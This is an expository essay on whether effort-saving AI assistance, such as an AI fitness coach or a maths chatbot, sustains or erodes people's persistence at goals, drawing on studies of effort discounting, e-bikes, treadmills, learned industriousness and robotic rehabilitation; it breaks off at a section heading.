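# Does AI Help That Saves Effort Strengthen or Weaken Persistence at a Goal?

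## What effort cost, assistance and persistence mean

AI assistants now do part of the work that personal goals require, such as drafting a revision timetable or counting calories. That makes the goals easier to pursue, and people tend to stick with things that are easy. But in some experiments, people who lost an AI assistant gave up sooner than people who had never had one. It is still disputed whether such help strengthens or weakens persistence.

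Suppose a woman wants to exercise three times a week and signs up for an AI coach that plans her week, reminds her on the day, encourages her and logs what she does. She still has to do the exercise herself. Google released a similar product, Health Coach, worldwide in May 2026. It is a subscription feature that runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google described it as "doing the heavy lifting for you". According to Google's instructions for users, it sets weekly targets with workouts to match, sends messages from morning to evening, turns a spoken sentence or a photo of breakfast into a log entry, and gives a breakdown of each workout afterwards.

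Whether she is still exercising next spring is a poor guide to whether she would be if she cancelled the subscription at Christmas, and vice versa.

### Persistence and its neighbours

*Persistence* means continuing to act towards a goal when doing so is difficult or stopping is easy. It can be harmful, as when a runner trains through a stress fracture. The best evidence of persistence is behaviour, such as sessions completed or problems attempted, because what people report about themselves can differ from what they do.

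People often fail to do what they intend. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, review a measure of this gap, the share of people who intended to do something and then didn't. An earlier meta-analysis put that share at 46% for physical activity. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that experiments producing medium-to-large changes in intention bring only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Intentions also change over time. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which roughly half the variation in people's intentions to exercise was within the same person over time, so someone who intends to exercise in January may not in March. A coach whose users say they feel keener has achieved something, but probably much less than the survey suggests.

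App use is another poor measure of persistence. Arigo, Jake-Schoffman and Pagoto (2024), in *The recent history and near future of digital health*, separate micro-engagement (clicks, pages visited, entries logged) from macro-engagement, which is engagement in the health behaviour itself. The two are often weakly linked. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change* notes that one intensive spell with a program is enough for some users to start a habit, while others need brief prompts for years. So if the woman stops opening her app in April, she may have given up running or stopped needing the app, and the usage figures would look the same either way.

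Performance is how well a task goes, and skill is what the person can do. The woman can keep running three times a week even if she is slower than last month. A student with a chatbot can hand in perfect answers without learning anything.

### When a person carries on

Effort is the intensification of mental or physical activity. *Effort cost* is how unpleasant or demanding a person finds the work a goal requires, which they weigh against its benefits. A simple rule describes the weighing. A person continues when

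(chance of success × value of the goal) − effort cost > value of the best alternative.

Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is worth 10 to the woman, she puts her chance of reaching it at 0.6, and her best alternative is worth 0. Before she counts the effort, the goal is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. At an effort cost of 7, the net value is −1, so she stops. If the coach cuts the cost to 4, the net value is 2, so she continues, as she would at any cost below 6. But if a friend offers a film worth 3, she skips the run even with the coach's help, because 3 is more than 2.

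The left-hand side comes from the theory of the expected value of control, which describes how people decide how much mental effort to put into a task. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the theory with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. Before each trial, a cue told participants how much money was at stake and whether the payment would depend on their speed and accuracy or be close to random. Across three studies, with 21, 44 and 35 participants, people gave correct answers faster when the reward was larger and when their performance determined the payment. The theory also accounts for giving up, since it holds that people start to disengage once a task is so hard that extra effort no longer improves their odds.

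These trials last seconds, though, and measure how hard people try, whereas people following an exercise plan must decide before every session whether to continue. *Disordered Decision Making*, a paper on apathy and impulsivity in Huntington's disease, describes persistence as a repeated check on whether the goal is still worth it given the alternatives. Exercise is hard to justify on that check because the effort is immediate and certain while the rewards are delayed and uncertain. Vitošević, Filipović and colleagues (2026), in *A Piece of the Neuroeconomic Puzzle*, found only twelve studies that connect the way people value effort with how active they are. The more that effort reduced a reward's value for people, the less active they tended to be, but most of the studies were observational, so the reason could be that being active makes effort feel easier to bear.

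In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) raise a philosophical objection to treating effort as a cost. They imagine someone reading a hard book for a book club (worth 10) when they could be watching television (worth 5). Reading feels effortful until the book gets good and its worth rises to 15. The effort then vanishes, although television is as tempting as before. Here effort seems to depend on how much more the activity is worth than its alternative. But cycling up a steep hill to a party is still hard work even if the value of the party rises from 10 to 1000. Holton and Holton conclude that "cost" means different things in the two cases, and that effort is the experience of resisting a signal such as fatigue, boredom or pain.

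The rule can still hold despite this objection, since it needs only that people act as if unpleasant work counts against a goal. But missing out on television belongs on the right-hand side, under the best alternative, and counting it as effort too would count it twice. The book example also shows that the terms aren't independent, because when a person begins to enjoy the activity, its value rises and its effort cost falls. And some people don't mind effort much. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports that participants strongly preferred the easy task overall, but a subset sometimes picked the harder one, especially when the prospect of reward went up.

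Three other ideas from psychology fit into the rule. *Self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires, affects the chance of success. It differs from what Frömer and colleagues call efficacy, which is whether effort affects the reward. The woman may be sure she can manage three runs a week but doubt that they will lower her blood pressure. *Autonomous motivation* means acting because one endorses or enjoys the activity, not because of pressure or reward. *Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a goal, plan or piece of work is one's own. The last two plausibly raise the value of the goal. Pressure can also get a person started, but by the reasoning in *When the Going Gets Tough*, it is unlikely to carry them through difficulty because it has no connection to what they value.

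*Automaticity* is the degree to which a situation triggers a behaviour without deliberate thought, and it is the defining feature of a habit. If the arrival of seven o'clock on a Tuesday is enough to make someone put on her running shoes, she isn't weighing anything up, so the rule hardly applies to her.

### What an assistant can take over

Pursuing a goal involves several kinds of work, and an assistant can take on some of them without the others. The right-hand column of the table shows which term in the rule each kind of help seems most likely to change.

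| Part of the work | In the exercise case | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | The coach sends a message that today is a running day | Effort cost; it also makes the choice come up at all |
| Planning | It sets weekly targets and picks workouts to meet them | Effort cost, and chance of success if its plan is better than hers |
| Deciding | It suggests today's session from her readiness, her progress and the weather | Effort cost |
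| Doing | It fills in the log and can shorten the run, but it cannot run for her | Effort cost |
| Encouraging | It tells her that one missed week is no disaster | Chance of success as she sees it |
| Monitoring | It counts her sessions against the target | Effort cost of keeping records; chance of success as she sees it |

A human coach also does most of these things. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) counts an AI system as coaching when it supports goal clarification, self-reflection, feedback, action planning, motivation or behaviour change. The list reasonably leaves out doing the task for the user, but this is where assistants differ most. An AI fitness coach may save the user other effort but leaves them the exercise itself, while a chatbot that solves a student's fractions can do all the work.

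*Scaffolding and fading* means giving support that lets a person do a task just beyond their present ability, then deliberately reducing it step by step. The coach might plan every session for the woman in the first month, let her choose between two options in the second, and ask her to plan her own week in the third.

*Reliance* is using an assistant for part of a task, whether or not this is good for the person. *Dependence* is reliance so great that the behaviour weakens or stops without the assistant. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, uses "dependence" almost neutrally, for a tool that has become part of someone's routine because it is useful. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, are closer to the narrower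 definition above. They don't count very long, intensive use as dependency while the user still functions independently. Under the narrower definition, the woman can talk to her coach forty times a day without being dependent on it, as long as she still goes out when her phone is broken.

### Persistence with the help and without it

*Aided persistence* is persistence while the assistance is still available, and *unaided persistence* is persistence after it has gone. In the worked example, the coach increased the woman's aided persistence by moving her from −1 to +2. If she cancels and nothing else about her has changed, the effort cost goes back to 7 and she stops. This doesn't show that the coach harmed her, because without it she would have stopped sooner.

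Once the coach is gone, it leaves harm or benefit behind only if something besides the effort of each session changed while the woman was using it. The coach makes each session take less effort, but it also changes what she gets out of the session. She may have run often enough for running to become routine, in which case she keeps going where she would once have quit. Or she may never have learned to plan a week around a late shift, and running without the coach may feel harder than it did before she had one. Then her unaided persistence ends up lower than if she had never signed up, even though her aided persistence was higher. This can happen because aided persistence depends on the help itself, while unaided persistence depends on what she still has when the help ends.

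A *withdrawal test* removes the assistance and compares people who had it with people who never did. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve twelve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, took the chatbot away without warning, and gave everyone the same three further problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence separate from ability. While people had the chatbot, they solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. After losing it, they solved fewer than the control group and skipped more, 20% of the problems compared with 11%.

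Such a test needs a comparison group because people tire and lose interest in any long task, so a drop after the help ends proves little on its own. Even with random assignment, the comparison can go wrong. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Of the 49 people excluded (a few for failing an attention check), 43 were in the control group, which left that group stronger than the one it was meant to match. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand and also gave the control group a sidebar that was later removed, so both groups experienced a removal. The gap in skipping shrank to 10% against 7%, small enough to be chance, though the gap in correct answers remained.

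Skips don't measure persistence alone. Someone who has practised less is less likely to solve the next problem, and under the rule that is a good reason to skip it. A withdrawal test can therefore show that help left people less willing to go on, but not whether they became less motivated or less skilled. It also can't show how long the effect lasts unless researchers test people again later, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes. Nor can it show whether the help should ever end. If the woman can keep her coach for life at a price she is happy to pay, her aided persistence may be the only kind that matters to her health.

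There are three main positions on how help that saves effort affects persistence. The first is that it sustains persistence, because people quit when the work takes more effort than the goal seems worth. The second is that it erodes persistence, because people who hand over the work lose the practice and confidence they need to carry on alone. The third is that the result depends on which effort the assistant removes, so taking over the chores around a goal helps persistence, while taking over the part a person learns from harms it.

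## The case that easier tasks keep people going

The woman with the AI coach plans to run three times a week for a year, which is 156 runs, and she could give up at any of them. Suppose each planned run carries a 10% chance that she quits for good. On average she quits at the tenth run, a little over three weeks in. If the coach halves that chance, she lasts until the twentieth. Small reductions in effort add up like this whenever a goal requires repeated action, so people who think easier tasks sustain persistence care about details as minor as where she keeps her running shoes. She may want to be fit as much as ever and still quit, because each evening she has to choose running over staying on the sofa.

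The argument relies on two regularities in how people choose. Effort makes a reward worth less to them, and so does delay.

### How effort and delay shrink a reward

*Effort discounting* is the drop in a reward's value to someone who has to work for it. Psychologists measure it by offering choices, such as £10 for squeezing a handgrip hard or a smaller sum for barely squeezing it. They adjust the smaller sum until the participant has no preference. If that happens at £7, the extra effort has made the £10 worth £3 less to this person.

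Repeating the procedure at several levels of force gives a curve. For physical effort, the curve often gets steeper as the work gets harder. One common formula is V = R − kE², where V is the value left after accounting for effort, R is the reward, E is the effort and k is the person's sensitivity to effort. With a reward of 10 and a k of 0.1, an effort of 9 leaves a value of 1.9, an effort of 6 leaves 6.4, and an effort of 3 leaves 9.1. Cutting effort from 9 to 6 therefore adds 4.5, while cutting it from 6 to 3 adds 2.7. If the curve has this shape, help that saves a given amount of effort adds the most value when the task is hardest.

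Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed the expected value of control, the theory behind the left-hand side of the decision rule, in 2013. On their account, a person takes each level of mental effort, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its chance at that level, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the effort. They then choose the level with the highest total. Suppose a student is revising for an exam that is worth 10 to her if she passes and nothing if she fails:

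| Concentration | Chance of passing | Effort cost | Net value | Net value if effort costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Full | 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 4.5 |

The student starts out concentrating moderately. If an assistant tidies her notes so that concentrating is half as hard, her best choice is to concentrate fully. So making work easier can lead people to put in more effort, which is the opposite of what critics of such help expect. But if the assistant could sit the exam for her with a 0.9 chance of passing, doing nothing would be worth 9, and she could not do better by working. The theory supports only help that makes a person's own work easier, because help that replaces the work gives her a reason to stop.

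Delay lowers the value of a benefit in a similar way. A standard formula divides a future benefit by (1 + k × days of delay), where k now measures the person's impatience. Suppose being fit in 180 days will be worth 100 to the woman with the coach, and her k is 0.05. Tonight that benefit is worth 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If she rates the effort of tonight's run at 12, she stays in. A month ago, when she sincerely planned the run, it looked worthwhile because the effort was in the future too. The benefit was then worth about 8.7 to her, and the effort counted for only 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8.

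If the coach reduces the effort of tonight's run to 8, she goes. If it tried to make fitness seem more valuable instead, it would have to raise the worth of being fit from 100 to more than 120 before she would go. This is because effort saved tonight counts in full, while a benefit next summer counts for a tenth of its value. This is the best argument for making the task easier rather than trying to make the goal seem more valuable.

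We can't tell from the formulas how many goals people abandon this way, rather than because they stopped wanting them. To find out, we need studies in which researchers made something easier and watched what people did. It matters a lot whether the researchers removed a one-time effort or a daily one.

### A hurdle that comes once

American students who want federal money for college must complete a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid. Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when someone helps families fill it in. They ran the trial at offices of the tax firm H&R Block, where low-income people had come for help with their tax returns. It covered 26,162 people in 156 offices in Ohio and North Carolina, according to *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs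 trials of anti-poverty programmes. Some families, chosen at random, got an estimate of the aid they could expect, and a tax preparer completed the form with them, using many answers from their tax return. Others got only the estimate, and a comparison group got neither.

Among high-school seniors whose parents got help with the form, 42% enrolled in college the following autumn, compared with 34% in the comparison group. Within three years, 36% had completed two years of college, compared with 28%. Families who got only the estimate did no better than the comparison group, so the form itself, rather than ignorance about the money, apparently held people back. A later national experiment that gave students information and remote advice is consistent with that. It had some effect on students who had not yet applied, but they received no more federal aid and did no better academically.

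These are large effects for a single sitting with a tax preparer, and they lasted for years. The gap between the groups was about 8 percentage points both at enrolment and after two years of study. The help brought more people into college, and they seem to have stayed about as well as anyone else, but there is no sign that it made anyone better at sticking with a degree. The families who had the help also received more financial aid, so studying may have stayed cheaper for them after the tax preparer was gone.

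Some of the work in an exercise plan is like this, such as joining a gym or choosing a programme. A coach that does it for the woman needs to succeed only once, and she can't easily undo it. Most of the hurdles she meets are different, because getting out on Tuesday doesn't make Thursday's run any easier.

### An effort that returns every time

Jakicic, Winters and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Intermittent Exercise and Use of Home Exercise Equipment on Adherence*, tested help with that kind of obstacle. They recruited 148 inactive, overweight women for an 18-month weight-loss programme and asked them to build up to 40 minutes of exercise, such as brisk walking, five days a week. They randomly assigned each woman to exercise in one stretch, in ten-minute bouts spread over the day, or in ten-minute bouts with a treadmill that the researchers delivered to her home and maintained.

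Splitting the exercise into short bouts also made it easier, and this helped for about a month. After that, women doing short bouts without a treadmill exercised no more than women doing long ones. Having a treadmill made no difference to how much women exercised in the first year. In months 13 to 18, when exercise was falling in every group, the women with treadmills exercised more than the other two groups. Their weekly exercise fell by 32 minutes from the previous six months, compared with 69 minutes for the short-bout group without treadmills. By the end, they had lost an average of 7.4 kg, compared with 3.7 kg in that group.

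This seems to fit the argument, since the help mattered most once enthusiasm had worn off, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Among women with a treadmill, 40% kept up at least 150 minutes a week throughout, compared with 31% of those doing short bouts alone and 25% of those doing long bouts. With about 50 women in each group, those differences could be due to chance. The figures for the last six months, the most important period for this argument, come from the women's own logs, which the researchers checked against motion sensors only in the first six months. The researchers also counted women who left the programme as doing no exercise. Six women left the treadmill group, compared with 15 and 12 in the others, so part of the treadmill's advantage may be that more women stayed. Staying is also a form of persistence, but the difference in dropout could be due to chance too.

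A treadmill removes obstacles to walking but doesn't make the walking itself less tiring. In Brown Alumni Magazine's *Try this at Home* (2007), Jakicic credited the flexibility it gave the women, who could exercise on rainy days or at night, and the article adds that the machine was a constant visual reminder. The women with treadmills reported using one for only 42% of their sessions, which fits the idea that it was partly a reminder and partly a fallback for bad days. The trial can't separate the effect of the saved effort from the effect of the reminder.

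An e-bike does reduce the exertion itself, but it doesn't replace the rider's effort, because the motor of a standard model runs only while the rider pedals. This is similar to the case of the student with the tidied notes, and people do respond by riding more. In *Everyday Pedelec Use and Its Effect on Meeting Physical Activity Guidelines*, Stenner, Boyen and colleagues (2020) compared two weeks on an e-bike with two weeks on an ordinary bicycle, in random order, for 101 employees in Hanover. People rode for 174 minutes a week on the e-bike and 99 on the bicycle. They found riding the e-bike less strenuous and their hearts beat more slowly, but they rode so much more that they used nearly 50% more energy in total. The comparison somewhat favors the e-bike, because the researchers lent people e-bikes of the type they preferred, while for the other two weeks people rode their own bicycles.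 Activity monitors worn all day showed no difference between the two periods, which Stenner and colleagues attributed to the monitors registering cycling badly.

A two-week study is too short to show much about persistence. *Do people who buy e-bikes cycle more?*, a Norwegian before-and-after study, covered up to six months. In that time, 39 people who bought an e-bike went from cycling 2.1 km a day to 9.2 km, while 142 people who wanted to buy one hardly changed. The buyers may have already decided to cycle more, but lending e-bikes to randomly selected people has a similar effect. Fyhri (2015) reported that 66 people who were lent one went from 0.9 to 1.4 cycling trips a day. *E-bikes and travel behaviour change* (Chevance, Bourne and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies in Northern Europe and found that people with access to an e-bike travelled about 5 km a day more by e-bike than control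 groups without one.

Whether e-bike users become more active overall is less clear. *A push for public health*, another Norwegian study, reports that total physical activity rose among e-bike users but not in a comparison group. However, *The effects of subsidising e-bikes on mode share and physical activity* (Sundfør, Berntsen and colleagues, 2024) found more cycling but no significant rise in overall activity when Oslo subsidised e-bikes.

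The explanation may lie in what the e-bike replaces. In *Physical activity of electric bicycle users compared to conventional bicycle users*, Castro, Gaupp-Berghausen and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in seven European cities, including 365 e-bike users, and found that e-bikers and ordinary cyclists were about equally active in total. E-bikers made longer trips, which made up for the easier pedalling. They also estimated how riders' weekly activity had changed after switching to an e-bike, measured in minutes multiplied by intensity. People who had switched from driving gained about 550 units and those who had switched from public transport gained about 800, but those who had switched from ordinary cycling lost about 200. The World Health Organization's recommended minimum is 600 units a week.

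Researchers in Germany put activity trackers on 1,250 e-bike users and 629 ordinary cyclists for four weeks and got a less favourable result. Only 22% of the e-bikers did 150 minutes of moderate or vigorous cycling a week, against 35% of the cyclists. The e-bikers were older, heavier and more often ill, and adjusting for age and illness did not remove the gap. But the study doesn't show how much the same people would have cycled without a motor, and some of them probably wouldn't have cycled at all.

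Making a recurring effort easier gets people to do more of the activity, at least for some months. Whether they end up better off depends on what they would have done otherwise. An electric bike helps someone who would have driven, but gives a keen cyclist slightly less exercise. Similarly, a coach that shortens a run on a tired evening helps a runner who would otherwise have skipped it, but not one who would have run the full distance.

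### Easier, or only more enjoyable?

The best year-long evidence on what keeps people at their goals comes from research on New Year's resolutions. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) asked 2,000 American adults in early January how enjoyable and how important their main resolution was, then surveyed them again in roughly April, August and November. On a seven-point scale, people rated their resolutions 6.3 for importance and 5.4 for enjoyment. Yet at every follow-up, people who had enjoyed the pursuit more at the previous survey said they had stuck to it better, while importance did not predict how well they stuck to it. People who completed their resolution had rated it 5.7 for enjoyment in January, compared with 5.2 for the rest, but the two groups' importance ratings were almost identical.

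Delay discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less, would explain this, since enjoyment comes at once and the benefits that make a goal important mostly come later. A dull but important resolution therefore offers little immediate reward on a given evening. Only 577 of the 2,000 participants answered all four surveys, though, and they judged their own success. Woolley and colleagues then tested the result by measuring the behaviour of 439 people who wanted to walk more. People who enjoyed walking more took more steps over two weeks, but people who thought it more important did not.

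Some of this evidence supports the case for easier tasks, because enjoyable resolutions also tended to feel easier, though the correlation was weak (0.23). Enjoyment still predicted completion when the researchers accounted for how easy people found the resolution and how long they expected to pursue it. The analysis did not test whether making a resolution easier would have helped.

The project's one experiment changed how enjoyable a task was while keeping the effort the same. Woolley and colleagues asked people to install an app that rates food and cosmetics when the user scans a barcode. They described it to one randomly chosen group as a fun game with surprising discoveries, and to the other as a source of useful information. Over the next 24 hours, the first group scanned an average of 11.6 products and the second 9.2. The result supports making a pursuit more enjoyable, at least for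 a day, but doesn't test the effect of making it easier. An earlier experiment they cite has the same limitation. In it, people returned to the gym more often when they could listen to a fun audiobook there.

In the decision rule, ease reduces the effort and enjoyment raises the value. Both act immediately, so either can change the decision. A coach that confuses the two will sometimes make a mistake. If the woman finds logging her meals tedious, logging them for her makes the plan both easier and more pleasant. But if what she likes about running is the hill at the end, a flatter route makes the run easier and less enjoyable. The resolutions study gives the coach a reason to ask which evenings she enjoyed, which the participants might not have thought of. When a separate group was asked what would predict sticking to a healthy-eating goal, most of their answers favoured importance.

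### What if the help ends?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who still had the help. The treadmills stayed in the women's homes for the whole 18 months, and the people who cycled more still had an e-bike. A critic can fairly say that the studies don't show what happens when the task gets harder again.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a person would keep going without help. A woman who owns a treadmill doesn't need to show that she would walk without it, because it lasts for years and nobody is planning to take it away. She can rely less on an AI coach, since she may stop paying or the company may change the product.

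The Hanover e-bike study happens to include a small test of what people do after help is withdrawn. Participants were randomly assigned to use either an e-bike or their ordinary bicycle first. About half had an e-bike for four weeks, two to get used to it and two of recording, then went without it for two weeks before the researchers recorded their ordinary cycling. The other half recorded their ordinary cycling before they were lent an e-bike. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they rode their ordinary bicycles, so a month of motorised help did not visibly put people off pedalling unaided. But with about 50 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

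The college-aid trial is the clearest case of a benefit that lasted after the help ended, but it lasted because the form had already been submitted. This gives little reason to expect a lasting benefit for someone whose coach has been planning every run, since next week's run will need planning too.

If a coach affects persistence only by changing how much effort each run takes, its effect should end when the coach is withdrawn, and people who had it should then persist as long as people who never did. Liu and colleagues did not find such a tie in their first experiment with fraction problems, which suggests that the chatbot changed something besides the effort, or made the same effort feel worse than before.

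## The case that easier tasks wear persistence down

People who think help erodes persistence can accept most of the case for easier tasks, including that the woman runs more often while a coach plans her week. But they doubt that, when she cancels, the effort a run takes will return to 7, its level before she signed up. It might rise to 8 instead.

On an ordinary evening, the extra point of effort changes nothing, because running is worth only 6 to her before she counts the effort, and she would stay in either way. But suppose her doctor has warned her about her blood pressure, and the goal is now worth 12.5 to her instead of 10, which makes running worth 7.5. If she had never had a coach, she would go out, with 0.5 to spare, but having had one, she falls 0.5 short and stays in. Someone who badly wants to be fit would run either way. So any harm falls on people who were already close to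 giving up, and a study of very keen people could miss it.

A person who has relied on AI help might find effort more burdensome, either because she is out of practice at finding hard work rewarding or because quick help has changed her idea of how much work is normal. She might also persist less even if the work feels no harder. She may never have found out that she can manage by herself, so she still thinks she is unlikely to succeed. And because people tend to care more about things they have worked for, the goal may be worth less to her than if she had done all the work.

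### Learning to like hard work

In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) proposed that effort becomes less unpleasant when a reward regularly follows it, because the feeling of effort takes on some of the reward's value. A dog comes to like the sight of its lead in much the same way. Rewards for easy work can also attach value to the feeling of low effort, and hard work then loses some of its value. If a coach congratulates a runner as warmly for a ten-minute stroll as for a hard run, she should gradually come to prefer strolling.

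Much of the early evidence came from rats. In one experiment that Eisenberger describes, some rats got food each time they ran down an alley, while others had to make fifteen trips for it. All of them then learned to press a lever that gave food after every press. When the food stopped, the rats that had made fifteen trips pressed more than the others, although pressing a lever has little in common with running. In another experiment, rats pushed either a stiff or a light lever for food, and later ran in an alley. After the food stopped, the rats that had pushed the stiff lever kept running at a much higher rate. With college students, the difficulty of a set of anagrams influenced how long they later persisted at an unsolvable puzzle.

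Recent experiments have tested the idea on adults with more careful controls. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, gave 121 students a memory task in which they watched a stream of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. After each block, they received between 1 and 60 cents. For one group, the payment depended on the block's difficulty and on how hard they were working, which the researchers inferred from the timing of their heartbeats. The other group received random amounts. All the students then chose the difficulty of their arithmetic problems, from one to five, knowing they could earn no more money. Those whose pay had depended on effort chose an average level of 3.10, and the others chose 2.87.

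That difference is small, and it was statistically significant only after adjusting for how good the students thought they were at maths. Clay and colleagues also ran five online experiments with 1,457 people. Only two gave a clear result on their own, but all five together showed a small, reliable effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

People may even come to enjoy the effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) used similar training with 194 people and measured activity in the muscle used to smile. During the unpaid arithmetic that followed, the muscle was more active in people who had been rewarded for effort, just after they finished a problem and especially after a hard one. However, a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues found only limited evidence that people kept choosing harder tasks once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the preference carried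 over to an unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reran the analysis in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* and reproduced its main results.

The case against the coach has a bigger gap. Clay's and Kraus's teams showed what happens when effort is rewarded. The critics' case depends on people coming to dislike effort when easy work is rewarded. Neither team tested this, because their comparison groups were rewarded at random rather than for easy work.

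Clay and colleagues also propose a reason why people usually avoid effort, and it supports the opposing case. People fail at hard tasks more often than at easy ones, and schools and employers mostly reward success, so people learn to associate effort with failure. A beginner who plans her own training badly and gets injured learns the same association. If a coach sets her a hard session that she can finish and praises her for it, she should come to like effort more.

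Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, had 238 people spend 15 minutes on a task they had been putting off. People who first broke the task into small steps reported more engagement than a control group. People who also received a short positive message after finishing each step were no more engaged, but they were more willing to carry on and found the effort more rewarding. These are self-reports, and people signed up for one of three identically described studies instead of being assigned at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

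Eisenberger's theory also implies a limit to how far the damage should spread. People learn the value of effort in a particular setting, and what they learn carries over best to similar settings. The woman could get used to making little effort with her coach and still work as hard as ever at her job. She could even learn that effort is rewarded when the coach is off.

### What feels like a normal amount of work

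A coach can plan a week of training in seconds. After three months of that, twenty minutes with a calendar may feel like a chore simply because she now compares it with seconds. One way to write this down is

felt cost = actual cost + ⅓ × (actual cost − usual cost),

where the one-third is only an illustration. Before she signs up, a run costs 7 and she is used to 7, so it feels like 7. With the coach, she gets used to 4. When she cancels, the run costs 3 more than she is used to, so it feels like 8. If this is what happens, the harm should fade as she gets used to 7 again, provided she keeps running for long enough.

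The best-measured parallel comes from physical rehabilitation, where engineers who build robots to help stroke patients move an arm or leg have run into a problem called *slacking*. According to *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, a patient may learn to supply only as much force as the task needs and leave most of the physical work to the machine.

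Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, used a model of how people adjust their force from one step to the next. In simplified form, it is

next force = f × current force + g × error.

The force is how hard a walker pushes against something that disturbs her leg, and the error is how far her foot is from its proper height. The error-correction term is the error multiplied by g, so a bigger error makes her push harder on the next step. The forgetting term is her current force multiplied by f. Because f is less than 1, her force shrinks at every step unless an error renews it. In ten people walking on a treadmill, f averaged 0.76 and g averaged 0.8 newtons per centimetre.

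Suppose a woman is pushing with 10 newtons to bring her foot to the right height. She forgets 24% of her force at each step, or 2.4 newtons at first, and an error of 3 cm is just enough to restore it. Now a robot holds her foot at exactly the right height. Her force drops to 7.6 newtons, then 5.8, and after five steps it is about 2.5. This happens without any decision to stop trying, because she pushes in response to her errors and the robot has removed them.

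Emken and colleagues designed a remedy called *assist-as-needed*. They wanted the robot to prevent large errors while helping as little as possible, so they had it minimise

½ × error² + ½ × λ × (robot's force)²,

where λ sets how heavily the robot's own help counts against it. The solution is a rule much like the walker's. At each step the robot keeps a fraction of its current force and adds a correction for error. The fraction is f ÷ (1 + λK²), where K is the stiffness of the leg, and it is always smaller than f. With the values they chose, it comes to 0.40. When there is no error, the robot therefore drops 60% of its force at each step, while the walker drops only 24% of hers. Because the help fades faster than she slackens, small errors return and she has to make up the difference.

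Emken and colleagues had ten healthy people walk with a robot that gradually reduced its help. The robot created a mock injury by pushing one leg upwards, with about 6% of the person's body weight, each time the leg swung forward. It then helped by pushing the other way. People learned to compensate for the upward push without making large errors. At first, the help never quite reached zero, partly because people's step height varies and the robot reacted to the variation. Once the researchers programmed it to ignore normal variation, the help faded out completely. Four of the ten also walked with a robot whose help faded more slowly than a typical walker's own force, a setting that should leave the robot doing the work. The researchers concluded that a robot must reduce its help faster than the person learning reduces their force.

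People don't always slack when a device helps them. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* describes an exoskeleton that helped stroke survivors lift their feet. Its developers expected the patients to come to rely on it. They didn't, perhaps because a display showed them how they were doing at every step. Healthy walkers didn't come to rely on it either, even mostly without the display, but they had the support continuously for only 50 steps.

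Slacking on a treadmill takes seconds and involves no deliberate choice, so it would be a stretch to apply the model to a woman planning her week. But the model does separate a drop in effort during help from a lasting loss afterwards. When the robot stops helping, the walker's errors return, and with the average values her shortfall in force roughly halves at each step, though in practice people took tens of steps to adapt to a push. She recovers because she keeps walking, whereas a runner who has a bad first week without her coach can quit before she gets used to the old effort again.

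### Finding out that one can do it alone

People judge what they can do partly from what they have already done. Success is good evidence of ability when they had no help, but otherwise it could be due to the helper.

Suppose the woman is unsure whether she is an organised person, who would manage her runs in 80% of weeks without help, or a disorganised one, who would manage in 40%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she puts her chance of success at 0.6, as in the running example. An organised person is sixteen times as likely as a disorganised one to get through four weeks alone (0.8⁴ ÷ 0.4⁴). If she does so, she should be 94% sure that she is organised, and her estimate of her chance of success rises to about 0.78. The goal is then worth 7.8 to her before she subtracts the effort, so she runs even when the effort is 7. With a coach, either kind of person would get through nearly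 every week, so she would learn almost nothing about herself from four good weeks, and her estimate of her chance of managing alone would stay at about 0.6.

But if she tries alone and fails in all four weeks, then by the same arithmetic her chance is about 0.4. Beginners often fail, and a coach keeps them from concluding too early that they are hopeless, though help also holds back the confidence of people who would have succeeded without it.

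The training experiments provide only weak evidence for this mechanism. In the laboratory, Clay and colleagues found that students who had been rewarded for effort also reported more enthusiasm for challenges, a trait related to self-efficacy. The two online experiments that measured this trait did not find the same effect.

### Effort already spent

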